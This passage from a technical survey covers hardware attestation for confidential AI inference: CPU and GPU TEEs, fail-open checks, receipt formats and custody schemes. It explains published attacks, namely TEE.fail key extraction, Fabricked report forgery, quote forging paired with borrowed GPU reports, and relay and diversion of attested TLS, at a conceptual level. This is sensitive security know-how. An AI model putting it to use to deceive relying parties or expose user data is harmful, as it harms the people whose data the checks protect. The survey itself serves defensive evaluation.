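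On the same day in May, the registry found that models running on Phala's own servers used a development version of the VM's operating system, which let the operator log in with full control over the VM. Those models passed both the CPU and GPU checks because the hardware accurately measured a system that allowed this login. A production version without remote login was available, but Phala had not switched to it.

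Phala warns in its current instructions that its standard client verifies the quote but doesn't distinguish between production and development systems. Customers who want to tell them apart have to run a separate verifier.

Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (August 2026) reported a similar problem at Venice. He encrypted prompts to a gateway that Phala runs for Venice, and confirmed that the gateway checked the attestation of the next machine. But the gateway used a development system, and the attestation did not show whether anyone had added a key for remote login. The gateway also recorded the results of its checks on the machines behind it but did not necessarily stop when one failed, so it could note that a GPU report was missing and send the prompt anyway. Bednar still considers the evidence much better than an ordinary provider's promise not to keep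 logs.

### When the evidence cannot be checked

Software that fails closed will sometimes refuse a good GPU. In the registry's May snapshot, a client that required both a valid CPU quote and GPU evidence would have refused 13 of the 22 entries, including some that were only slow or unreachable. The nine successful GPU checks took 2 to 6 seconds. The two Chutes models took 37 and 66 seconds to return their evidence, so a client with a 30-second limit would have timed out on both.

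Failing open avoids these interruptions but gives little protection from a dishonest host. If the check runs in a gateway or a VM on the host's network, the host can block the connection to NVIDIA's service. If the check runs in the user's software, the host can withhold the GPU's evidence. In either case, software that continues without a result lets the host turn off the check. For the hospital, a late summary does much less harm than exposed notes, so its software should refuse to continue without a result and try again.

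The proxy for Venice returns one error code when GPU evidence is missing and another when the verifier is unavailable, which makes refusals easier to handle. The hospital's staff might retry after a verifier outage but ask the host to explain missing evidence.

Saving a recent result helps with short outages. *bitrouter-attestation* reuses a successful result for ten minutes and a failed one for one minute. It saves failures to avoid overloading NVIDIA's service, but only briefly, so that a temporary fault does not block a model for long. During those ten minutes, the library would not detect a change in the GPU's state. It can still check each response's signature against the attested keys, so an answer from a different server would fail that check.

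How long to trust a token depends on how quickly the hardware could change and how much the user would lose if it did. The sample token from Kostal and colleagues is valid for eight hours, and Intel's for five minutes. The Kostal draft assumes that nobody adds or replaces a GPU after the VM has started. A relying party that doubts this should request new evidence more often, whatever the token's expiry time.

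Because Tinfoil's design checks the GPU when a VM starts, an outage of NVIDIA's service might prevent new VMs from starting, but those already running would not need to contact it. This makes Tinfoil more reliable for the customer, but the evidence about the GPU is older.

### A receipt that omits the GPU

The hospital might need to show an auditor months later how it handled a patient's notes. The signatures from NEAR AI and Phala help with this, but each company has its own format. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a standard receipt for a single response. The program in the confidential VM signs a record with these contents:

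- fingerprints of the model, the request and the response;
- the time at which the model finished;
- measurements of the VM;
- a fingerprint of the CPU's attestation document.

An auditor would verify the receipt's signature and then obtain the attestation document. The document has to match the fingerprint, pass the CPU manufacturer's checks and commit to the key that signed the receipt. Without these checks, the auditor knows only that some unidentified program signed a log entry.

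The receipt can refer to only one attestation document, and the July 2026 draft supports only two kinds of TEE, Intel TDX and AWS Nitro Enclaves. A server with an H100 can issue a receipt, but it covers only the CPU's side. The draft forbids anyone from presenting the receipt as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode. A provider can't add the GPU's evidence as an extra field, because software that follows the draft must reject any receipt with a field it doesn't recognise.

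Tsyrulnikov suggests that a later version could pair the CPU's receipt with evidence from the GPU. Until then, the hospital would have to save the GPU's token separately and record which response it goes with. The VM usually obtains its attestation when it starts, so even a receipt with both kinds of evidence would not establish the machine's state at the moment of the response. The fingerprints would identify the request and the response, but they would not prove that the model produced one from the other.

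## October 2025 to August 2026: valid reports from the wrong machine

All the services described so far depend on the CPU's quote. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that, according to The Hacker News (2025), extracts secrets from the TEEs in Intel and AMD processors. On Intel's processors, those secrets include keys that can sign false quotes.

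### Physical attacks for under $1,000

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack that the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers had disclosed four weeks earlier. Another group had published a similar attack called Battering RAM. All three attacks use an interposer between a processor and its memory. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), states that the two earlier attacks were specific to third-generation Xeon servers, which use older DDR4 memory.

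The WireTap attack obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The researchers used the key to forge SGX quotes that Intel's verification library accepted. They then used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that runs private programs, and received a secret seed that the network's members share.

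*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the problem to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, and so to TDX. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as vulnerable. Chuang, Seto and colleagues again put the cost at under $1,000, using secondhand equipment, whereas earlier work had cited about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a host has.

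The researchers obtained the key that certifies quotes on an Intel server whose status was "UpToDate", meaning that Intel considered it fully patched. An attacker needs the server only once, and can then use the key to sign false quotes on any computer, including one with no TEE.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program running inside a SEV-SNP VM. This result is narrower because the key belonged to the program and does not sign AMD's attestation reports. Still, if a service proves its identity with a key inside the VM, anyone who copies that key can impersonate the service. On Intel hardware, the researchers similarly took a private key directly from a Secret node and used it to obtain the network's master key. Better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have stopped them.

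### How a false quote hides an ordinary GPU

If the CPU's quote is genuine, a host should not be able to pass off a borrowed GPU report. Suppose the hospital's host installs an A100 and tries to supply a report from an H100 elsewhere. The approved software in the VM requests the report through its own driver, from the GPU attached to that VM, and the A100 cannot produce one. The host would have to change the software to accept a report from another source. But the CPU measures the software and signs the measurements, so the hospital would see that they no longer match the approved ones.

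The link between the GPU and the VM therefore depends on the approved software. NVIDIA's report does not establish that link, because its list of claims has no entry for the CPU or VM using the GPU. A host that can forge the quote does not need to run the approved software, so it can present a borrowed report alongside the forged quote.

The hospital's software would then see the following:

| Check | What the hospital's software sees | What has happened |
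|---|---|---|
| Nonce in the CPU quote | The number it sent | The host put the number into a quote it wrote itself |
| Signature on the quote | A certificate chain leading to Intel | The host signed with the help of a key taken from a real Intel server |
| Platform status | "UpToDate" | The status belongs to the server that the key came from |
| Measurements of the VM | A match with the approved software | The host copied the approved values |
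| Key for encrypting the prompt | A match with the fingerprint in the quote | The host created the key and can decrypt the prompt |
| GPU report | A valid signature, the right nonce and correct measurements | An H100 in another computer signed a genuine report |
| Signature on the answer | A match with the attested key | The host signed an answer that its A100 computed |

Every check passes, because each one tests something that is either genuine or under the host's control. A fresh nonce doesn't help, since the host can forward it to the H100 and wait for the reply. Intel's composite service would probably accept the evidence too, because it has the quote and the GPU report checked separately. The hospital would then receive a genuine token signed by Intel.

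Chuang and colleagues showed this with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running programs in TDX VMs. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, a host for Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

The GPU that signs a borrowed report does not have to do any of the hospital's work. A host could use one H100 to supply reports for many ordinary GPUs, as long as nobody noticed the same identifier in several places. A single customer would have trouble noticing, because it sees only the reports it requests.

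The hospital's host could also use a key that someone else had extracted, without ever opening a server itself. If the hospital accepts quotes from any up-to-date Intel server, its notes are only as safe as the least protected of those servers. Intel can revoke a key that it knows has leaked, but an attacker has good reason to keep the leak secret.

### "Out of scope"

Intel replied that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and states that it plans no mitigation.

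A software update could not fully solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues trace it to how server processors encrypt memory. Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger protection but could encrypt only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of that protection so that the server design could encrypt up to a terabyte. The researchers say Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors through a microcode update, so they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

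In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described another attack that requires physical access, this time on the security processor that manages SEV-SNP. AMD again called the attack outside its threat model but released firmware to mitigate it, with fixes dating back to November 2025. AMD may have acted in this case because it could fix the problem in firmware.

The makers designed these chips for data centres, where the operator is responsible for physical security. Chuang and colleagues don't dispute this, but they object that many services use the chips precisely so that customers don't have to trust the operator. BuilderNet, for example, uses TDX VMs to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars in value each month. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets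 and trade ahead of its users without detection.

The makers' position is a defensible description of what they sell, but it doesn't help a customer whose provider has promised protection from the provider itself. WireTap recommended that networks stop letting just anyone join as a trusted member and require further permission. Some services have since begun checking where a server is or keeping a list of approved processors.

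Nertney and Mandakolathur count interposers among the threats that NVIDIA's confidential mode should withstand. TEE.fail doesn't directly contradict this, because the interposer goes on the CPU's memory and the H100's memory is inside the chip package. But the H100 needs a confidential VM to operate in confidential mode, and Intel and AMD don't promise that their processors will withstand interposers, so in practice the hospital gets only their weaker guarantee.

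### Fabricked: forging AMD reports with software

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed in *FABRICKED* that a host can sometimes forge SEV-SNP attestation reports by changing only the software that starts and runs the server.

The attack exploits the fact that two components configure the processor during start-up. AMD's security processor sets up SEV-SNP, partly by creating a table that records the security status of every 4-kilobyte page of memory. The hardware checks this table before allowing access to a page. The motherboard's start-up firmware configures some of the routes that data takes between parts of the processor. The host can replace that firmware, and AMD's threat model treats it as untrusted. Schlüter and colleagues found that malicious routing could stop the security processor's writes from reaching the table. The security processor then treated SEV-SNP as active even though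 the protection was not in place.

The hypervisor could then read and change a confidential VM's memory, forge its attestation report, and run it in debug mode without SEV-SNP detecting this. If the hospital's notes were in that VM, the host could copy them before the driver encrypted them for the H100, without substituting the GPU. A host that wanted to use an ordinary GPU could pair the forged AMD report with a borrowed NVIDIA one, as it could with a false Intel quote.

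Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw in August 2025, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) made it public on 14 April 2026. The fixes for its main server processors had come out several months earlier:

| EPYC series | Fix released | Minimum SNP firmware value to require in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 7003 | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D, with a mitigation bit of 4 |
| 8004 and 9004 | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C |
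| 9005 | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 |

A dishonest host has no reason to install the fix, so the relying party has to refuse any report with a value below the minimum. Between the release of the fixes and the announcement in April, customers had no public explanation of why they should insist on the newer firmware.

AMD's bulletin understates the problem in two places. Its description mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but its table of fixes includes three older series. Its severity score of 5.9 out of 10 counts a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues could read a VM's memory as well as change it. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* lists both effects. Google applied the fix to its own servers before it published the notice.

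Researchers also found a related attack, BreakFAST, which again let a host forge AMD's reports and put a customer's VM into debug mode. AMD (2026) lists firmware fixes for it from December 2025.

Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to examine Intel's equivalent checks but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, so these findings are not evidence that TDX is safer.

### Flaws in TDX

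On 11 August 2026, Intel published advisories on a group of flaws in TDX and the software around it. According to Google Cloud, the flaws affecting its service could let a host with administrator access bypass attestation checks, reach restricted registers or decrypt a VM's memory. They affected all of Google's TDX VMs, and Google updated its servers before announcing this.

One advisory (Intel, 2026) describes three flaws in the TDX module. Another (Intel, 2026) describes a flaw in the Alias Checking Trusted Module, which looks for different addresses that lead to the same memory. A third (Intel, 2026) concerns the library that verifies quotes.

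| Component | Affected versions | Possible effect | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX module | 1.5.28 and earlier on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons; 2.0.16 and earlier on Xeon 6 | Disclosure of data, greater privileges for the attacker, or a crash | 6.8 to 7.0 |
| Alias Checking Trusted Module | Firmware on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 | Greater privileges for an attacker who controls the start-up code | 8.5 |
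| Quote verification library | 1.14 to 1.23 | Missing security details in the result of a check | 4.3 |

Intel found all of these flaws itself and rated the attacks highly complex. It described the flaws only briefly and didn't explain how an attack would work, so outsiders cannot easily judge how practical one would be. Intel (2026) also released a microcode update for a separate flaw in Xeon 6 that might disclose information. These flaws followed another group of TDX flaws in February. According to Intel (2026), some of the February flaws might have let an attacker gain greater privileges.

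The flaw in the quote verification library has the lowest score in the table, but it may be the easiest for a customer to overlook. The library runs wherever someone verifies a quote, which could be on the hospital's own computer. Even if the host updates every server, the hospital's software might still receive too little information to recognise an insecure platform until the hospital installs version 1.24 itself.

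A careful operator can also draw the wrong conclusion from a version number. Flashbots, which works on BuilderNet, reported in *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) that it had fixed the relevant flaws in its affected systems with version 1.5.25 of the TDX module. Intel's advisory on the three TDX module flaws lists versions up to 1.5.28 as vulnerable. Flashbots did not include that advisory among the four it considered related to its systems, and added that BuilderNet had no untrusted users with administrator access. Its assessment may be right for its own servers, but a customer who set 1.5.25 as the minimum version would accept a module that Intel considers vulnerable to other flaws.

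Unlike TEE.fail, these flaws have fixes, so a relying party that reads the platform's status can refuse servers that have not installed them.

### Evidence attached to the wrong connection

A user can also receive genuine evidence from an intact machine while connected to a different one. Most internet services encrypt their connections with TLS. During the opening handshake, the two sides agree on encryption keys and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds evidence from a TEE, so the user can check what kind of machine is at the other end.

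In slides from 19 July 2026, Sardar (2026) lists three attacks on this arrangement:

- In a replay attack, the attacker presents old evidence as new.
- In a relay attack, the attacker obtains fresh evidence from a genuine machine over one connection and presents it to the user over another.
- In a diversion attack, the attacker steers the user to a different machine from the one the user intended to reach.

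Sardar found that attesting before the handshake allows replay and diversion attacks, while attesting during it allows diversion and relay attacks. He says the underlying problem is that the evidence is tied to an unauthenticated server. The evidence may prove that the server is a confidential VM with approved software, but many servers could fit that description.

In a relay attack, the hospital could unknowingly connect its software to the attacker's server instead of the model's. The attacker opens a second connection to a genuine confidential VM and passes along the hospital's nonce. The VM returns valid evidence containing that nonce, and the attacker forwards it. The hospital accepts the evidence and sends its notes, which the attacker decrypts, reads and passes on to the VM. The answer comes back by the same route, so nothing seems wrong.

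The attack works against designs whose evidence contains only a nonce, since the attacker can use the same nonce on both connections. According to an earlier draft on the IETF website, Meta's private AI service ties its evidence to a nonce that the client sends during the handshake. *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's response, lists four vulnerable systems: Cocos AI's own, Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet had presented these findings to an IETF working group in January 2026. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, and concluded that none of the four reached even the weakest level of binding between the evidence and the connection.

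The proposed standards have similar problems. Sardar's July slides list three IETF drafts as vulnerable. One is a revision of a draft that its authors withdrew, and it uses a new binding method. The September version of *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), which Sardar and his co-authors submitted to the IETF, argues that the new method still allows relay attacks because it does not include a secret shared by the two ends of the connection.

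The August version of *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026) calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, citing a severity score of 7.5 for this flaw against 5.9 for Fabricked. This comparison is less convincing than the analysis itself, because TEE.fail has no score and Fabricked's score leaves out the loss of confidentiality. The draft also reports another class of attacks on a working system, which could lead to three more entries in the public catalogue of flaws, each with an expected score of 9.1. Sardar and his co-authors were still disclosing these attacks privately to the affected parties.

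*TEE Anchor* (2026), a design for confirming which organisation a machine belongs to, considers both attacks less alarming. It argues that a strong design puts session-specific data, such as the server's certificate, into the evidence, so an attacker cannot relay the evidence just by copying a nonce. CENSUS's test program did this with a fingerprint of its certificate. *TEE Anchor* also considers diversion dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack, because an intact TEE would protect the data wherever it was.

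That argument is reasonable for a user who accepts only well-guarded and fully updated servers. But on a rental marketplace, an attacker could divert the hospital to a server with an interposer attached. That server might run the approved software and produce a genuine quote while the attacker extracted its keys. Fabricked and the TDX flaws could make an unpatched server dangerous even if the attacker had no physical access to it.

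Attesting after the handshake avoids both relay and diversion. By then, the server has proved its identity with a certificate, so an outsider can't easily substitute another machine. The two ends also share a secret unique to their connection, and the server can tie its evidence to that secret. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different secrets, so evidence from one does not match the other. *TEE Anchor* also expects this approach to prevent relay attacks. Attesting after the handshake also requires less change to TLS than attesting during it, which Sardar (2026) marks as "invasive" in slides from April 2026.

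*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another way to bind evidence to a connection, called TLSLatch, which works with existing server programs. During a normal handshake, the server sends a fresh public value, *Y = g^y*, and keeps *y* secret. TLSLatch puts the following fingerprint into the evidence:

*b = H(Encode(server-role tag, group, Y))*

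Here *H* is a hash function, the tag shows that the value came from the server's side, and the group identifies the mathematical setting for the key exchange. The user's software calculates its own fingerprint from the value it received. If the evidence came from a different connection, the two fingerprints will not match. TLSLatch must also confirm that *Y* belongs to an active connection on the confidential VM, or an attacker could ask it to attest a value created elsewhere.

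These methods show that the evidence belongs to the connection, but the hospital still has to decide which machines to accept. A server's certificate identifies the service, not the hardware behind it. A host that runs the service can get a certificate for any server it owns, including one it has opened.

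## 2025 to 2026: tying the GPU to the virtual machine and the machine to a known site

New PCIe standards help tie the GPU to the confidential VM by letting the CPU's trusted firmware authenticate the GPU. Separate schemes help establish who has physical control of the server by adding signed evidence of who owns it or where it is.

### Admitting a GPU to the confidential VM

With an H100, the driver in the confidential VM authenticates the GPU and exchanges encrypted data with it through shared buffers. Newer hardware can move much of this work into the CPU and the PCIe link. SPDM still authenticates the device, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic on the link, and TDISP controls when a device may join a confidential VM. Gu and colleagues name two trusted components involved in this, a TEE Security Manager on the CPU side and a Device Security Manager on the device side.

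If the hospital's server supported all three standards, its GPU would join the VM roughly like this:

1. The hypervisor assigns the GPU to the VM. The GPU cannot yet reach the VM's private memory.
2. The CPU's security manager opens an SPDM session with the GPU and collects its certificates and measurements.
3. The two managers set up encryption keys for the PCIe link.
4. The CPU's security manager tells the GPU to lock its configuration, including the address ranges through which the VM will control it. If the host then changes a locked setting, the GPU leaves its trusted state and stops handling the VM's data.
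5. The VM's software examines the locked configuration, the certificates and the measurements, and decides whether to accept the GPU.
6. If it accepts, the CPU allows the GPU to read and write the VM's private memory directly. Trusted traffic on the link carries a marker called the T-bit.

In Intel's version, TDX Connect, the TDX module acts as the security manager. The GPU becomes part of the VM's trusted computing base, the set of components that can break the VM's security if they fail. In AMD's version, SEV-TIO, the security manager is AMD's security processor. A unit that keeps a table of the devices' security attributes uses it to control which memory each device can reach.

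The hospital is not present for any of this, so it needs a record in the evidence. None of the TDX quote fields that CENSUS lists is for an attached device. The VM's software can supply the record by adding a fingerprint of the GPU's certificates and measurements to one of the quote's four accumulating registers. A verifier could then compare the fingerprint with the GPU's own evidence, and a match would give it a concrete reason to mark all the components in a token as bound.

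| | Shared buffers | TDISP and link encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Who authenticates the GPU | The driver in the VM | The CPU's trusted firmware, after which the VM's software decides whether to accept |
| How data travels | The VM encrypts it and copies it to a buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it | The GPU reads the VM's memory, and hardware encrypts the traffic on the link |
| What the GPU can reach | Only what the VM puts in the buffer | The VM's private memory |

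Slides from Intel (2024) present the change mainly as a way to avoid the extra encryption and copying. The change also removes many of the exposed queue positions and message headers that Gu and colleagues found in the shared buffers. But a flaw in the GPU's firmware could do more damage, because the GPU would no longer be limited to data that the VM chose to send.

TDISP adds modest protection against borrowed reports. On an H100, the driver already derives its encryption keys from a session with the GPU, so a GPU elsewhere that only signs a report cannot decrypt the VM's data. With TDISP, the CPU's firmware authenticates the GPU, and that firmware is harder for a host to replace than a driver. But a host with a signing key extracted by an attack such as TEE.fail can forge a quote recording a GPU that never joined any VM. Encrypting the PCIe link doesn't prevent the extraction, because the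 attacker places the interposer on the CPU's memory.

### Partial support for TDISP

Blackwell GPUs can work with TDISP, but they still used shared buffers as of driver version 590. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Wang and colleagues date both CPU designs, TDX Connect and SEV-TIO, to 2023. Of the 51 accelerator TEEs in their survey, 43 suit only one type of accelerator, but these two are among the exceptions. In *Confidential Computing*, Intel promises a secure channel to PCIe accelerators from any manufacturer.

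The public clouds show little sign of having switched to TDISP. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced a preview of confidential VMs with Blackwell GPUs on Google Cloud. They describe encryption between the CPU and the GPU but don't mention TDISP. Kostal and colleagues also assume shared buffers in their sample token for Microsoft's Azure. Customers should therefore assume that a cloud GPU uses shared buffers unless the provider documents otherwise.

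### Execution, measurement and custody

Even a perfect link between the CPU and the GPU reveals nothing about the building they are in. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that discussions of TEEs run together three separate claims:

- **Execution:** the hardware encrypts the VM's memory and isolates it from the host.
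- **Measurement:** signed evidence identifies the software and its configuration.
- **Custody:** a known party physically controls the hardware and protects it from tampering.

Intel and AMD provide the first two. Customers often assumed that a valid quote also covered the third, until the attacks of 2025 showed that someone with physical access could forge a quote. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) adds that the attestation report does not even identify the cloud provider the customer is trusting.

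The post illustrates this with Google's start-up firmware for confidential VMs, which Google publishes as a binary file. Anyone with a TDX server could run that file in a basement and get a quote that looks the same as one from a Google data centre.

The post compares what several providers offered in the first half of 2026:

| Provider | Does the evidence identify the operator? | Main limitation |
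|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | Yes, because AWS signs it | It has no hardware memory encryption of the Intel or AMD kind, and only AWS can sign |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through the certificate of a virtual TPM | The TDX quote measures a Microsoft program beneath the customer's operating system, and outsiders cannot match it to the published source code |
| Google Cloud (TDX and SEV-SNP VMs) | No | Outsiders can inspect the firmware file but not rebuild it from source |
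| OVH and OpenMetal | No | A quote from their servers looks the same as one from an attacker's garage |
| Phala Cloud | Partly, through human witnesses | The scheme is at an early stage |

The certificates Google signs for its virtual TPMs identify the customer's VM and project, but an ordinary TDX quote is not tied to them. The main idea of the first custody scheme is to create that tie.

### Checking the CPU against a TPM

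In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines a quote from a confidential VM with one from a TPM whose certificate the cloud company issues. The CPU's manufacturer vouches for the processor and software, and the cloud company vouches for the server's location.

One version is for VMs on a host that the cloud provider manages. The TDX quote and the virtual TPM's quote both contain measurements of the VM's start-up, so a verifier can compare them. The VM can also compare them internally and report only whether they match, to avoid revealing the cloud region and zone that the virtual TPM's certificates often include. The customer still has to trust the provider to run the virtual TPM honestly.

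The stronger version is for a rented physical server, where a third party may control the hypervisor:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor and the program that supplies virtual TPMs. It records the results in two registers of the server's physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a fingerprint of the key's public half.
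3. The confidential VM puts a fingerprint of the same public key in its CPU quote.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives the CPU and TPM quotes. It checks the signatures, the nonce and the key's fingerprint, and compares the start-up measurements.
5. The verifier confirms that the physical TPM's certificate comes from a cloud company it trusts.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues designed these steps to defeat a "mix-and-match" attack. Suppose the hospital's host runs the VM on a server in its basement and forwards every TPM request to a server at a cloud company. If both servers run the same software, their start-up measurements match, so comparing them alone would not reveal the forwarding. The certificate identifies the cloud server, and the key works only on a server with approved host software. That software must also reject signing requests from a VM on another computer, so outsiders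 need to be able to review it.

The researchers prove that DCEA ties the VM and the TPM to the same machine even if the host controls all the software around them. The proof assumes that the host cannot tamper with the hardware or forge its signatures. A host with a leaked Intel key could rent a genuine cloud server and write the fingerprint of that server's TPM key into a false CPU quote. To catch this, the verifier would also have to check that the processor identified in the quote belongs to the cloud company.

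The prototype ran on Google Cloud, the only one of five providers that offered everything both versions need. Over 500 runs, a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce a quote and the CPU about 0.05 seconds. Comparing measurements took another 0.2 seconds, and the researchers put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. The stronger version may be slower, since a physical TPM took about 0.55 seconds and the CPU quote took 1.1 seconds on a local physical server. With the comparison, that adds up to almost two seconds, or less if the TPM and the CPU work at the same time. Either delay is tolerable once per session but noticeable if the hospital repeats the check for every prompt.

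DCEA covers the CPU and the TPM but not the GPU, so the hospital would still need the VM's software or TDISP to connect the H100. It also doesn't yet suit AMD's processors, because SEV-SNP has no registers for measuring software after launch.

### A signed statement of ownership

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is simpler. The cloud company signs a statement that a particular server belongs to it, and the verifier matches the statement to the CPU's quote. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes how this works:

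1. The cloud company records the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys.
2. When a server first starts, it generates a second identifier, which a factory reset can replace. Intel signs a manifest connecting this identifier to the processors inside.
3. The cloud company signs an ownership statement for the server with that identifier.
4. The CPU includes the identifier in every quote, and the verifier looks for a valid ownership statement that contains it.

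POE is particularly useful against stolen keys. If someone extracts a signing key from a server in a garage, quotes signed with it can still be traced to that server. A hospital that accepted only servers endorsed by its cloud company would reject those quotes. The safety of its notes would depend only on the servers on the company's list, not on every up-to-date Intel server.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the format of the statement. It allows one organisation to sign on behalf of another, so the signer may not be the owner. Because anyone could sign a statement that names a respected cloud company, the hospital has to decide in advance whose signatures to accept.

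The draft provides no way to revoke an individual statement. It recommends short validity periods, but Intel's tool for creating statements defaults to five years. A factory reset makes a server's old statements useless by giving it a new identifier, but somebody has to perform the reset. *Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, points out that a dishonest or compromised data centre could therefore move an endorsed server somewhere else, and the server would keep passing until its statement expired or the provider updated its records.

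They also note that POE doesn't check the hypervisor, which a host could use to spy on a VM without touching the hardware. DCEA does check it, but it requires a TPM and measured boot, which many providers don't offer. The two methods could work together, with POE confirming the owner and DCEA confirming the state of the host's software.

Adoption depends on the cloud companies. The Ethereum forum post attributed the delay to Intel because the tools for POE did not yet exist. Bronk and colleagues report that by July 2026 Intel had published open-source tools for creating and checking the statements. The statement is still delivered separately from the quote. The forum post also reports finding no equivalent for AMD. This affects the Google Cloud preview announced by Lugani and Narjala, because its Blackwell machines use AMD processors.

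### Human witnesses

POE requires the operator to sign a statement. A group of companies and blockchain projects has started a registry, also called Proof of Cloud, for servers whose operators cannot or will not sign one. Its plan has three levels. At the first, people confirm that a particular provider controls particular hardware. The second would add DCEA's TPM checks, and the third would monitor the hardware continuously.

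According to the forum post, only the first level was working when its author reviewed the project. The project's rules require a public, append-only log of approved hardware, but outsiders could not yet search one. Someone also has to verify each processor, which is impractical for a large fleet.

Witnesses can provide evidence that does not come from the operator, which none of the other schemes so far does. But a visit establishes only what the witness saw that day. If the operator attaches an interposer the following week, the registry entry stays the same. The hospital would need to know who the witnesses were and how often they returned before it could judge how much to trust an entry.

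### Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would run part of its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in Google's data centres. PCC handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, and until then it had run only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system built from Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are Blackwells.

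Each of these parts was already available. Apple added rules about how they have to support one another:

- **A hardware ledger.** Apple keeps an append-only record of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. Nobody can remove or alter an old entry without leaving evidence, so it should be difficult to slip an unrecorded server into the fleet or to hide one afterwards.
- **Two roots of trust.** For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, the software's attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent manufacturers.
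- **Host software under inspection.** Apple does not rely on TDX alone to keep out a hostile hypervisor. It treats the firmware, the host's software and the VM's software as parts of the system that must be open to inspection and closed to administrators.
- **Separate keys.** A dedicated confidential VM holds the attested keys and accepts no outside input. Someone who broke into the program that reads users' requests would still not have them.

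The second rule addresses the weakness that TEE.fail exposed, because in PCC an attacker with an extracted Intel key would also have to defeat another company's chip. Apple does not specify which manufacturers vouch for each component. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Titan as the root of trust for the server's start-up and hardware, so Titan's attestation is the one most likely to be paired with Intel's quote.

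Apple also keeps control of the software, because its devices trust only PCC software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Google therefore cannot authorise a modified version by itself, although it can for its own Private AI Compute. PCC users still have to trust Apple not to authorise a modified version, but Apple no longer owns the data centre, and each company has a reason to watch the other.

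Apple announced these protections before they were all in place, saying that PCC on Google Cloud would move gradually towards the full set during a summer preview. It also promised to update its PCC Security Guide later in 2026 with details of the research programme, but does not appear to have published the update by early December.

| What outsiders may be able to examine | What the companies have said |
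|---|---|
| The software that runs on PCC | Apple will publish every binary |
| The host's software | Apple and Google have developed an open-source version |
| Running servers | Apple will give researchers access to live servers in a research mode |
| The hardware ledger | Apple describes it as cryptographically verifiable, without stating who can read it |
| Apple's procedures for preparing servers | Apple commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the PCC provisioning system |

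The ledger is the least clear of these. If only Apple can read it, it helps Apple supervise Google but gives users no independent evidence. If researchers can read it, they could look for unexplained additions. Even a public ledger would not reveal tampering with a server already listed.

Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, reported that an outside security researcher, Drinor Selmanaj, had found a software flaw in PCC that let an attacker write files with full privileges and redirect data about the AI system's operation. The flaw may not have been in the Google Cloud version. A second root of trust does not remove such flaws, because both roots can correctly identify software that contains mistakes.

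### Three tests

The hospital could judge each method by how it would fare against three opponents: a host that pairs a borrowed GPU report with a forged CPU quote, a technician who takes a bribe to spend a few minutes alone with a server, and a cloud company that attacks its own machines.

| Method | Borrowed report and forged quote | Bribed technician | Dishonest cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
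| TDISP | Fails, because the forged quote can record any GPU | Protects the PCIe link but not the CPU's memory | Same as for the technician |
| DCEA | Fails unless the verifier also checks who owns the processor | Assumes that this does not happen | Can detect altered host software, but not an opened server |
| POE | Stops it unless the key came from an endorsed server | Fails if the technician takes a key from an endorsed server | Fails, because the company signs the statements |
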